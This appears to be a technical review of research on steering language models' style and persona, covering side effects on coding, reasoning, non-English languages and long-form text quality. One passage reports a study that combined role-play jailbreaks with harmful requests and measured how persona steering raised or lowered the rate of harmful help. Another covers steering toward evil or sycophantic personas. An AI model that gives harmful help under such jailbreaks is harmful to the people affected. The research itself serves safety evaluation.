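Published tests of persona steering mostly use the same few benchmarks. Braun cites an earlier experiment in which MMLU fell by only a couple of points when researchers added or subtracted a steering vector at its original length. *Steering at the Source* (2026) used MMLU, IFEval and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Steering only selected attention heads generally reduced performance the least, though with harmful personas, other methods sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less. None of these tests included programming tasks.

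The work on code has mostly concerned other kinds of edit. *Failure by Interference*, a 2025 study of why models misplace closing brackets, strengthened the attention heads that handled brackets well and then ran HumanEval. *Failure by Interference* (2025) reports these scores:

| Model | Before | After | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 30.48% | 29.87% | 50 to 49 |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.58% | 17.07% | 19 to 28 |
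| Pythia-6.9B | 10.36% | 10.97% | 17 to 18 |

The last column is calculated from the 164 problems. Llama's gain would be only about 1.4 standard errors if the runs were independent. A net gain of nine problems would be strong evidence if the model had lost none, but much weaker if it had gained 20 and lost 11. When the researchers strengthened up to 60 heads instead of 20, the other two models lost 1 to 1.5%. The study shows that an edit can leave simple coding nearly intact, at least in old models that were already weak at it. The result may not apply to edits of register, because register isn't part of code the way brackets are.

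*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) steers models towards secure code at strengths from 1 to 10. The difference in means worked better than a probe's weights for every type of vulnerability tested, as in the earlier results on truthfulness and sentiment. But programmers would normally count security as part of doing the job well, so a gain in security is weak evidence of what happens when an edit is meant to change only the wording.

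Readability is closer to style. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) computes steering vectors for it and tests them on problems adapted from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. Adding the vectors made all the tested models significantly more likely to answer "yes" to questions about readability. This measures the models' answers about code, which could change even if the code became no clearer or stopped working. The missing test is to run the programs before and after steering and compare how many pass.

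A brief search found no study that does this for a change of register or persona, and no direct test of long mathematical reasoning under such an edit. The search may have missed studies, but the evidence is too thin for a developer to rely on. The nearest coding result, the drop in pass rates in *Constitutional adapters*, gives some reason for concern.

### Long chains of reasoning

An edit could harm long reasoning more than the usual benchmarks suggest, because small errors add up. Suppose an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99.8%, and one wrong step ruins the answer. On a five-step word problem, accuracy falls from 99.5% to 99.0%, which is almost certainly too small a loss to detect on GSM8K. Over 200 steps, it falls from 82% to 67%. Models often notice and repair their own mistakes, so the real loss might be much smaller, but an edit could also affect how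 often they check their work.

Sun and colleagues' edits for shorter reasoning show that a model can sometimes write less without losing accuracy. But they aimed to change the reasoning itself, while a developer who dislikes replies that read like press releases probably wants to change only the final reply. A weight edit affects both the reasoning and the reply. With an activation edit, the developer could wait until the model finishes reasoning before turning the edit on.

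The developer should also test with reasoning on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice containing different shares of subtly harmful answers. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share grew. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much of the change as real reasoning did, though that estimate is uncertain. Kaplan measured misaligned behaviour after training, so the result may not apply to the accuracy of a model with a style edit. But if reasoning can hide one kind of change, an edited model that scores well with reasoning on may still score poorly with it off.

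For coding, a reasonable test would combine several benchmarks to reach well over a thousand problems, sample each answer several times and run every program. It should include tasks that take many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault across several files, because an edited model may still write a 20-line function correctly but fail at a task that takes an hour. Reading the new failures is worthwhile here too. If the edited model puts a friendly sentence inside a code block, the program will fail for a reason unrelated to the model's programming ability, and changing the output format may fix the problem.

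## Effects on languages other than English

The four pairs about the bookcase, the fern, the train and the Python error are all in English. A direction computed from them captures how English marks register, mostly through word choice and contractions. Japanese and Korean also mark it in verb endings, and even a friendly note from a shop about a late delivery would normally use polite ones. An edit based on English pairs might remove those endings and make the shop sound rude, or it might not change the register of Japanese.

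A style direction computed from English pairs could also point partly toward another language. Corporate English favours words from French and Latin, such as "commence", over Germanic ones, such as "start". If a model represents "commence" a little like the French "commencer", subtracting the corporate direction would also push French text away from French. This is only a guess, but a developer can check it by comparing the corporate direction with directions for languages.

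### Language as a direction

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found language directions in two small models by running PCA on the activations of 20,000 translated sentence pairs and keeping the component that best separated the two languages. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering English prompts towards Chinese at layer 18 of 24 produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% when steering with random vectors of the same size. Steering also worked between English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, so the directions don't just represent the script.

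Srivastav then tried to erase the language of Chinese prompts by setting the projection to the average for the two languages. This had no effect at early and middle layers, but at the last layer the share of Chinese characters fell from 89% to 18%, and the model wrote mostly in English. An edit that accidentally weakens the language signal could therefore make the model answer users in English. In the late layers of the other model, Llama-3.2-1B, even random pushes partly switched the output to another language, so a strong style edit might do the same even if it has no language component.

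A language component would also distort register measurements. Suppose a Japanese reply lies 10 units from its English translation along a language direction, and the corporate direction has a cosine of 0.3 with that direction. The Japanese reply then scores 3 units more corporate than its translation, a difference as large as the gap between the average corporate and plain replies in the earlier example. Ablating the corporate direction would also remove those 3 units, which would move the reply 0.9 units back towards English along the language direction.

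The Assistant Axis may be a real example of a style contrast that also includes a language contrast. In the word lists that Yoo and colleagues computed for each axis, the role-play end of the English axis favoured Chinese literary words, such as those for "eternal" and "astonishing", while that of the Chinese axis favoured casual English words, such as "really", "funny" and "guys". Moving away from the assistant persona might therefore also move the model towards the other language, but they didn't test this by steering. Some of these words are probably artefacts of the method, since German erotic vocabulary appeared at the role-play end in 28 of the 31 languages.

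### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues computed an axis for each language. They had GPT-5.6 Sol translate 50 questions and the system prompts for 30 roles, such as alien and doctor. They then repeated Lu and colleagues' procedure in Qwen, using only the role answers that a judge model rated as fully in character.

The other 30 axes had an average cosine of 0.743 with the English one. Yoo and colleagues grouped the languages by their share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web:

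| Share of web pages | Languages | Average cosine with English | Role answers fully in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82% |
| 0.1 to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68% |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 38% |

Differences in the number of answers (last column) can't explain much of the pattern, though an axis computed from fewer answers is noisier and noise lowers cosines. Two independent extractions of the axis had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If the two languages shared one true axis, noise of that size would still leave a cosine of about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93, between them, but the measured value was 0.378. The pattern also held when Yoo and colleagues used every answer, whether or not it was in character.

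A large amount of training text in a language doesn't guarantee that its axis will be similar to the English one. The Chinese axis had a cosine similarity of 0.621 with the English axis, the lowest of the 11 high-resource languages, although Qwen comes from a Chinese company and was presumably trained on a lot of Chinese text. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona includes more rule-following, but they couldn't test this without access to the training data.

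The axis was also shorter in low-resource languages, which means that default and in-character answers lay closer together. An edit with a fixed threshold can therefore affect languages differently. English was the only language whose average default activation lay above the floor that Lu and colleagues had set for capping. In the other 30, capping would push even ordinary answers towards the English assistant persona, most strongly in the languages with the least text. If register behaves the same way, corporate Swahili might never reach a ceiling set on English corporate prose, so the edit would leave Swahili replies unchanged.

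Steering with another language's axis made less difference than the cosines suggest. Yoo and colleagues combined a role-play jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, 51.1% of Qwen's answers gave useful help with the harmful request. Steering towards the assistant end reduced this to 22.9% at the highest strength they report, and the English axis worked almost as well as each language's own. A language's own axis did better by 1.8 percentage points at one low strength, but the difference wasn't significant at higher strengths. Steering away from the assistant end raised the rate to 57.7%, and the rate was 2.1 points higher on average with a language's own axis than with the English one. That gap is small, but steering in this direction had little effect overall.

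These tests measured harm, so they don't show whether an English axis damages reasoning in Thai more than in English. No native speakers checked the translations, and the steering results come from one model. A register direction also may not differ as much between languages. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier work that found refusal directions nearly parallel across 14 languages, though another study found that an English refusal signal carried over only weakly to four African languages.

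### Language edits in the weights

Xu and Sheng treated languages as styles and edited Llama 3 8B to answer English prompts in another language. The judge that scored their other styles gave these averages out of 10 on the same 320 requests: French 7.25, German 7.18, Italian 7.10, Portuguese 7.05, Chinese 6.85 and Japanese 6.60. The English baseline was 7.89.

The edits reliably changed the language, apart from some technical terms such as "Blockchain", which stayed in English. It is much less clear that they caused the drops of 0.64 points in French and 1.29 in Japanese, because the baseline is the unedited model answering in English. Xu and Sheng give no score for the unedited model answering in French or Japanese. Llama 3 8B may write worse Japanese than English, in which case much of the drop would appear without any edit. The judge may also be stricter or less reliable in Japanese. To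 isolate the effect of the edit, they would need to prompt the unedited model to answer in Japanese and score those answers the same way.

French scored slightly above 7.13, the average for the eight edited styles, so changing the language doesn't necessarily do more damage than changing the tone. But these edits change the language on purpose, whereas a developer who edits register wants Japanese answers to stay correct and in Japanese. None of these scores measures whether they do.

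### Removing language in the middle layers

Changing the strength of the language signal can also help. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, removed part of this signal from the middle layers of ten models and strengthened it again near the top. They reasoned that a model works through a problem in a form that depends little on language, and needs the language mainly to choose its words at the end.

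They translated 7,500 competition mathematics problems into ten languages by machine and averaged the last-token activations for each language. They split these averages into a part common to all languages and a few directions, u₁ to uᵣ, along which the languages differ. The edit is a partial ablation of the prompt's activations along those directions:

h' = h − λ × Σ uᵢ(uᵢ·h)

λ was between 0 and 0.4 in the middle layers and between −0.4 and 0 in higher layers. A negative λ amplifies the remaining language signal. If one middle layer used 0.4 and one higher layer used −0.4, the signal would end at 0.6 × 1.4, or 84% of its original strength, assuming no layer in between added to it.

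The average MGSM score rose for all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Here are the results for four of them on MGSM and two other tests. XWinograd tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to when only common sense can settle it.

| Model | MGSM | XWinograd | Translated MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.8 to 70.8 | 68.1 to 74.0 | 61.3 to 63.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.6 to 80.0 | 83.1 to 84.8 | 71.2 to 71.7 |
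| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.7 to 48.2 | 63.9 to 65.5 | 48.5 to 52.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.3 to 84.6 | 86.8 to 88.2 | 76.3 to 79.1 |

The consistent gains are less impressive than they look because Zhao and colleagues chose the strengths by searching for the best results. The search included a strength of zero, so a model that the edit harmed could be left unedited. They don't mention using separate data for this search. Two of their tables also give different MGSM averages for the same unedited model, 56.4 and 55.8, a difference larger than the smallest gain. The better evidence is that accuracy tended to rise as they removed more of the language signal and to fall as they amplified it, a pattern that choosing the best setting wouldn't produce.

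The drawback was that removing the signal from the upper layers made models switch to English in their answers, particularly for questions in Thai, Bengali and Swahili. With strong removal in QwQ-32B, accuracy on Thai questions rose by more than ten points while the share of answers in Thai fell from 90% to below 40%. The two changes may not come from the same run, since Zhao and colleagues say they focused on middle layers for accuracy and higher layers for language. If they do, some of the accuracy gain may come from letting the model work in English.

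The language signal is easiest to disrupt in the upper layers, so it may be safer to leave them out of a weight edit than to edit every layer, as Xu and Sheng do. A style edit that weakens the language signal could raise an MGSM score while making the product useless to someone who can't read English.

### Adding a language vector to the prompt

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, added a language signal to a model's activations, which also improved its reasoning. They gave the model six worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. For each language, they computed a vector by subtracting the average activation on English examples from the average on their translations. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer for part of the prompt, such as the English examples.

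In tests covering 19 languages, average accuracy rose for each of three models on each of three datasets. On MGSM, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.0% to 65.9%, while giving it translated examples instead raised accuracy to 68.2%. The layer, strength and position were chosen on separate validation problems, so these gains are more trustworthy than Zhao and colleagues'. Each language had only about 84 test problems, but over three repetitions the 95% interval for the average gain was 3.0 to 7.8 points.

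They also tried other vectors of the same length. The vector for the most similar language gave 63.6%, the one for the least similar language gave 62.1%, and random vectors gave 62.4%. About 1.4 points of the 4.9-point gain could therefore come from almost any vector of that length, and the rest seems to depend on the language.

This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result if both edits reduce a mismatch. Removing the language signal from a Thai question brings it closer to the form in which the model reasons best, and adding a Thai signal to English examples brings them closer to the Thai question. In both cases the model could still do arithmetic after its language signal changed. But Kirtane and Huang kept all the worked reasoning in English, so their experiment gives little evidence of how well a steered model writes in Thai.

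### Controlling language and style together

If a register edit weakens the language signal, the developer could add a second edit to preserve it. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to do this that resembles capping. A linear probe at each layer estimates how strongly the activation indicates the wanted language. If the estimate is below a threshold, the method moves the activation just far enough to reach it, so it would make no change to a reply that was already clearly Japanese. For most of the eight models tested, this worked at least as well as adding a difference in means and needed far less tuning.

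Adding a second edit can cause its own damage. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) combined steering towards nine languages with steering for seven kinds of behaviour, including formality and humour, in nine models. They computed the behaviour directions from English text alone. Their combined score, out of 100, was high only if the answer was in the right language, showed the right behaviour and, where the behaviour test didn't already cover it, was relevant to the question.

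With both directions at constant strength, the average score was 49.6. It was 70.6 when the target language was English but only 26.5 for Arabic and 32.7 for Russian. Simply asking for the language and behaviour in a prompt scored 72.4. The English directions were not the main problem, because the same directions worked well once their strength could vary. For each direction d at each layer, Gurgurov and colleagues trained a gate that sets the strength from the current activation:

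h' = h + d(w·h + b)

Training adjusts only the gate parameters w and b, while the model and the direction d stay fixed. Gates trained separately scored 64.8 when combined, but gates trained together scored 82.5, with 79.7 for Arabic. The two gates applied edits with opposite signs more often when trained together, so each was adjusting to the other. The directions had low cosine similarity, which again would have been a poor guide to how the edits interact.

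Steering with two constant pushes lowered accuracy on four knowledge and common-sense benchmarks from 70.7% to 41.6%, averaged over two Llama models. The joint gates kept it at 63.9%, still nearly seven points below the unsteered models. The benchmarks are normally in English, so some of the loss may come from pushing the model towards another language while it answers English questions. Gurgurov and colleagues ran no mathematics or coding tests. A gate could also help with register, because it can learn a different strength for Swahili than for English, but only if its training data includes enough Swahili.

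### A multilingual test

A sound test starts with pairs in English, a few other well-resourced languages and at least two low-resource ones, with native speakers writing or correcting both sides of each pair. The developer then computes a direction from each language's pairs. The cosine between two languages' directions is most informative when compared with the cosine between directions computed from two halves of the pairs within each language, as in the Swahili calculation. If the languages' directions agree, their average is reasonable to use for all languages. If they don't, the developer needs a separate direction, or at least a separate threshold, for each language.

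Next, the developer runs MGSM before and after the edit and records the language of every answer. Zhao and colleagues used a classifier called GlotLID, which recognises more than 1,600 languages, and counted the reasoning and the final reply separately. That distinction is useful because a user may not mind English reasoning behind a Thai reply. The unedited model needs the same count. On MGSM, the Qwen3 models used the question's language only about 27% of the time before any edit. Here are invented results that show why accuracy isn't enough:

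| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong language before | Wrong language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| German | 78% | 77% | 2% | 3% |
| Swahili | 40% | 46% | 10% | 60% |

Average accuracy rises from 68% to 69.3%, but most Swahili speakers now get an answer in another language. A large loss of accuracy in one language can also have little effect on the average. If an edit lowers accuracy by 15 points in Swahili and doesn't change it in MGSM's other ten languages, the average falls by only 1.4 points.

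*Cognitive Enhancement* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this, though with prompts rather than edits. They told Llama 3 8B to answer MMLU questions as an expert, and gave that instruction in different languages. Accuracy was 61.8% with the instruction in English, 59.4% in French and 33.3% in Khmer. The average over the seven languages other than English was 54.2%, so a reader who saw only the average would not know how low the Khmer result was. A developer who compares a style edit with a prompt for the same style should therefore write the prompt in several languages too.

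MGSM has 250 problems per language, too few to detect small losses. If the edited and unedited models give different results on 7.7% of them, the typical rate for GSM8K in Singh's data, one language supports an equivalence margin of about 4.4 points. Pooling all 11 languages gives 2,750 answers but only 250 distinct problems, so the margin would fall between 1.3 and 4.4 points. The developer also needs a model that can do the task before it is edited. Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.4% of the Swahili problems without any edit, so it had little accuracy to lose. The grading program should accept numerals in other scripts, since a Bengali answer to the honey problem might be "২২".

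MGSM covers only mathematics, and a correct number can sit inside badly written text. For ordinary replies, Michaelov and colleagues propose three checks, all of which an answer must pass:

- A classifier must identify the right language.
- The meaning must be closer to a correct reference answer than to an incorrect one.
- The text must be about as predictable, to a simple statistical model of the language, as unsteered text is.

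The last check uses word-sequence statistics because a neural model may give too high a score to the repetitive text that neural models tend to produce. None of the three checks measures register, so native speakers should also judge a sample of replies without knowing which came from the edited model. They can tell whether a Korean reply has become plain or merely impolite.

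## Loss of text quality that benchmarks miss

In English too, a badly written response can contain a correct answer. Most benchmarks grade a letter, a number or a program, while users read whole paragraphs. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues measured both correctness and writing quality while steering Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a character who expects every effort to fail.

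### Broken text with a normal MMLU score

They computed the directions with the persona-vector recipe and added them at one layer to every token of the reply. For each setting, they generated 200 replies from 20 new questions under ten system prompts, and averaged the results over five runs. GPT-4.1-mini scored every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. On the coherence scale, 0 means the text isn't valid English, 50 means it rambles, and 100 means it shows a clear understanding of the question and no sign of confusion.

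Coherence fell once the push was strong enough in either direction, but it fell sooner and faster when steering amplified a persona than when it suppressed one. In one set of examples, the system prompt had already told Qwen to be funny, and the user asked how to recycle household items:

| Steering strength | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
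| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

At strength 1.0, steering raised humour by 3 points and lowered coherence by 33. At 1.5, the reply opens with a strained but readable joke about sarcasm and ends in a string of "like" and "no". Each row is a single reply, and other personas stayed more coherent. A passionate post about saving a bookshop scored 91.9 for coherence at strength 1.0.

MMLU scores fell by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucinating, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. IFEval scores declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at weaker strengths, so IFEval couldn't serve as an early warning. Perplexity, measured by feeding each reply back into the unsteered model, tracked coherence inconsistently. In Qwen it worsened about equally in both directions although coherence didn't, while in Llama it followed coherence more closely. A conference slide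 for *Steering at the Source* adds GSM8K to the measures that failed to predict which direction would do more damage.

### Why short answers survive

An MMLU answer can be a single letter. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the activation at the last token of the prompt, so an edit applied only to the reply's tokens may not affect that letter. Even if the model writes a short sentence before the letter, the edit acts on only a few tokens.

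Small risks per token add up over a long reply, as they do over a long chain of reasoning. If an edit gives each token a 0.5% chance of making the rest of the reply incoherent, 99.5% of one-token answers are unaffected, but only 22% of 300-token replies are. The damage can also compound, because the model continues from its own odd sentences and its attention heads read earlier activations that the edit has shifted.

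Reply length can't fully explain why benchmarks miss this loss of quality, since IFEval replies may be long too. But IFEval uses programs to check things like word counts and commas, and nonsense can pass those checks. Repetitive text can also score well on perplexity, because once a model starts repeating "like, no, like, no", each word is easy to predict from the ones before it.

### Tracing personas to three heads

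Izawa and colleagues suspected that the damage came from steering the residual stream, which mixes the outputs of all earlier layers. They therefore looked for the components that write the persona into that stream.

They computed the persona vector, a difference in means, at the input and output of every attention and MLP block, then compared layers by cosine similarity. In the residual stream, the vector changed direction gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after attention layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and then stayed nearly constant. Average activations on 1,000 ordinary questions mostly shifted at other layers, so the sharp turn seems specific to personas, though this is less clear in Qwen.

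Next, they divided the chosen attention block into heads. The block's output is the sum of what its heads write, so its persona vector F is also a sum, with one vector fᵢ for each head. The head contribution score is

score of head i = fᵢ · F

The scores add up to the squared length of F. For example, if three heads contribute (3, 1), (1.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0), then F is (4, 2) and the scores are 14, 8 and −2, which add up to 20. The third head has a negative score because it writes against the persona.

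Heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen scored high for nearly every persona, as did three heads in layer 14 of Llama. Izawa and colleagues call these Style Modulation Heads. For hallucination in Qwen, three heads in layer 19 scored high instead.

They also intervened on the model, because a high score doesn't show that a head causes the persona. When they steered the output of one block at a time, the traits rose substantially only at the attention layers they had identified, and steering MLP outputs did very little. Steering any one of the chosen heads alone also raised the traits. When they set heads to zero while the system prompt asked for a persona, trait scores dropped sharply, but coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.

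That last test is weaker than it looks. In Qwen, the full drop came from removing high-scoring heads from layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn, so it involves more than three heads. Coherence, MMLU and IFEval also stayed stable when random heads were removed, so stable scores don't show that the chosen heads are separate from the model's knowledge. The drop in the trait scores is better evidence, because removing high-scoring heads from other layers hardly changed those scores.

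A developer could look for register heads in the same way, or use the more direct method in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026). This method starts from contrasting long responses, such as verse and prose, estimates how much each head mediates the difference, and steers the heads that mediate it most. If both methods identified the same heads, the developer could trust the choice more.

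### Steering the heads instead of the stream

Izawa and colleagues compared five places to steer, each at many strengths. For every coherence level from 80 upwards, they took the highest trait score that a method reached without falling below that level, then averaged the results. These are the scores for amplifying each persona at three of the five places:

| Persona | Qwen: stream after MLP | Qwen: stream after attention | Qwen: three heads | Llama: stream after MLP | Llama: stream after attention | Llama: three heads |
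|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 14.3 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 29.4 |
| Sycophantic | 22.7 | 40.1 | 49.3 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 31.4 |
| Hallucinating | 48.2 | 62.7 | 69.0 | 26.4 | 56.3 | 38.5 |
| Humorous | 17.8 | 29.6 | 60.7 | 25.9 | 42.4 | 66.5 |
| Loser | 43.1 | 33.7 | 50.7 | 40.4 | 45.6 | 53.8 |
| Passionate | 90.3 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 87.7 | 92.4 | 94.5 |

Steering the heads scored highest of the five places in eight of these twelve cases. It scored highest or tied for highest in all twelve suppression cases, where the score appears to be 100 minus the trait score. For example, when Llama was prompted to be evil, steering the stream after the MLP gave a suppression score of 43.8, and steering the heads gave 99.9.

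The passionate persona is the closest to a change of register. Its prompts ask for vivid, rallying language, and their opposites ask for "clinical, impersonal diction". Amplifying passion moves the model away from detached prose, roughly as the developer wants, but steering the heads beat steering the stream after the MLP by only 4.5 points in Qwen and 6.8 in Llama. The advantage was much larger when suppressing passion (20.3 and 33.2 points), but that moves the model towards detached prose.

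### Is noise in the residual stream to blame?

Izawa and colleagues explain the result by saying that steering the residual stream amplifies unrelated information there, such as knowledge of facts, places and dates. This can't be literally true, because the edit h' = h + αv leaves h unchanged, so any unrelated information it amplifies must be in v. A vector computed from the stream could well contain such information, because every layer up to that point has contributed to the stream.

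In these two models, attention output is added directly to the stream, so adding a multiple of f₃, f₅ and f₂₈ to the three heads is the same as adding that multiple of f₃ + f₅ + f₂₈ to the stream just after the attention block. Steering the heads therefore also edits the stream, but with a different vector.

The published scores can be used to test whether noise from earlier layers caused the damage. Two of the five places edited were the attention output and the residual stream just after it, and edits at both end up at the same point in the model. The vector for the attention output comes from one attention block, while the vector for the residual stream comes from everything written up to that point. If noise from earlier layers was the cause, the attention output's vector should do better, but it did worse in 16 of the 24 comparisons.

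Other heads in the same block could still add noise, in which case leaving them out would help. Restoring the heads that write against the persona usually lowered the score, though the researchers had hoped it might protect coherence. The range of strengths tested may also have favoured the three heads. Their effect grew more gradually, so more of the tested settings probably fell in the coherent range. The weakest push tested on the stream was 0.5. Testing weaker ones would show how much of the gap this explains.

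The result also generalizes less well to larger models. In Gemma-3-12B, many attention layers amplified the persona when steered, and coherence stayed high even at the maximum trait score, so there was little lost coherence to restore. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most effective layer differed between traits, and the contribution scores only partly matched the effects of steering. Both models had some heads that stood out, but a developer can't assume that three heads in one layer will be enough, especially for a register nobody has tested this way.

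### Steering strength in written summaries

Summaries are useful for testing steered text because they can be checked against a source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) had 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers in one, three or ten sentences. For each property (topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability), they computed a difference in means from 100 pairs of texts, then steered with it at strengths from −5 to 5.

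In Llama 8B, similarity to a reference summary stayed stable for sentiment steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell outside that range. For toxicity, which safety training discourages, similarity dropped substantially above a strength of 1. Quality was much worse beyond a strength of 2 in all the models, though the larger ones withstood stronger steering.

As the steering strength increased, the model first invented facts that fit the steering direction, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then repeated words associated with it. Readers will notice the repetition, but the invented facts may be harder to spot because the text is fluent. Word-overlap metrics can miss them too. For example, changing "rejected" to "approved" in "The council rejected the plan to close the library" makes the sentence false, but eight of its nine words still match.

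Readability is the property closest to register, and Braun and colleagues found that steering it led to invented facts much less often than steering sentiment did. In Llama 1B, news summaries had an average difficulty score of 6.00 under a neutral prompt, 5.00 when the prompt asked for simple language, and 4.94 with steering at strength 1. Raising the strength to 2 made the summaries harder to read on average, with a score of 5.40, and the scores varied twice as much between summaries.

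Prompting had a negligible effect on quality. Combining it with moderate steering gave the best trade-off between control and quality, because the same change needed weaker steering. In Gemma 12B, shifting sentiment by about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 took a steering strength of 0.5 with a prompt and about 1.5 without one. Skipping steering at any token whose activation was already past the average positive example reduced the damage but weakened control.

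Side effects on the other measured properties were rare. Steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering towards negativity didn't make them toxic. The cross-effect matrix also contained one-way effects like this. Measuring four properties gives far fewer chances to find such effects than measuring 67.

### Concise replies seem less expert

Less corporate prose will often be shorter, which can change how competent a reply seems. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found this in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, using prompts rather than steering. They told three models to adopt one of 12 styles, such as concise, friendly or polite, and had Qwen3-8B compare each reply with one written under a neutral prompt. Qwen3-8B rated the concise reply more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons and more helpful in 23.2%, where 50% would mean no difference.

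They used steering only to try to repair the loss. These are the win rates against neutral replies in Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Seemed more concise | Seemed more expert |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for concise | 81.2% | 28.1% |
| Prompt for concise and expert | 48.2% | 70.9% |
| Prompt for concise, steer towards expert | 36.7% | 66.0% |

Steering made the replies seem expert again, but they then seemed less concise than replies given without any request for concision. Prompting for both styles did slightly better on both measures.

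Cho and colleagues didn't check whether the concise replies contained more errors, so their results concern apparent expertise, not capability. Prompting for expertise usually made replies longer, so the judge may have rated replies as more expert partly because they were longer. The same bias could raise the score of a corporate reply full of filler. But a short reply may also have lost a caveat or step that the user needed. To distinguish judge bias from lost content, the developer can list the facts and steps that each answer requires and count how many remain after the edit.

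### Warmth and factual reliability

Some evidence that tone can affect accuracy comes from fine-tuning. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth and empathy also makes models more sycophantic. This doesn't show that the directions for warmth and accuracy overlap, because fine-tuning can change many weights and behaviours at once.

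It is still relevant because the style specified for the warm rewrites resembles a plain register. The instructions specify contractions and an informal style, as if writing to a trusted friend. They also require every factual detail, equation and block of code to stay the same, limit added length, and forbid new bullet points. If the rewrites followed these instructions, an obvious mismatch in facts or layout seems an unlikely explanation.

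But the same instructions ask for reassurance and for validation of the user's feelings. A model trained on such replies could plausibly learn to validate the user's claims too. If so, a developer who wants plain prose could avoid some of the damage by leaving comfort and agreement out of the contrast pairs. Nobody seems to have tested this for a register direction, and the 3.4-point drop on TruthfulQA after Xu and Sheng's weight edits is reason enough to check. The test should include both neutral factual questions and questions from users who first state a false belief.

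### Measuring long replies

A long-form test needs replies at least as long as the ones users will receive. The developer should score each reply in sections, for example every 100 tokens. If quality starts out normal and then drops, the damage builds up during generation, and scoring only the opening will miss it.

Repetition is easy to measure. Braun and colleagues measured it as the share of two-word sequences in a text that are distinct, and found this the most sensitive of their automatic quality measures at moderate strengths. "Like no like no like no" contains five such sequences but only two distinct ones, so it scores 0.4. Longer texts repeat more, so the developer should compare passages of equal length.

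Invented facts need a separate check. For summaries, a person or a model can split the reply into claims and look for each one in the source. For open questions, the developer can list the facts an answer needs in advance, then count how many the reply omits or contradicts.

The developer should also report how many replies fail outright, because an average can hide them. If 95 replies score 94 for coherence and five score 10, the average is 89.8, which looks acceptable even though one reply in 20 is close to gibberish.

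### Weaknesses of model judges

Coherence scores depend on the judge's instructions. In *Steering at the Source*, the prompt for the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100, but it also defines 100 as containing no hallucinations. A fluent reply with an invented date could therefore reasonably get a high or low score.

Three people checked that judge by comparing 60 pairs of replies, and on average they agreed with its choice of the more coherent reply 91.7% of the time. But every pair matched a reply that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30, so this agreement doesn't show whether the judge can distinguish 78 from 84. Such small differences matter because the main comparison between steering methods counted only settings whose average coherence was 80 or above.

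Style can also affect the score directly. In a check of the judge, low-scoring replies often had words in capitals and few line breaks. Those replies may have been incoherent, but a judge could also mark down a sensible reply for unusual formatting. Plain prose could lose points too, because people write in fragments and change the subject without a transition, and a judge accustomed to tidy assistant prose might score that as confused.

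A judge from the same family as the tested model may add another bias. In Cho and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B judged a set of replies that included its own. Adding a second judge from a different developer would show whether the ranking depends on the judge.

Before testing the edit, the developer can give the judge plain replies written by people and found clear by other readers, along with corporate versions containing the same facts. If the judge consistently scores the plain versions 8 points lower, a similar drop after the edit may reflect the judge's bias toward corporate style. The developer should also include some replies with a false claim or a missing step, because a judge that misses planted errors will probably miss errors caused by the edit.
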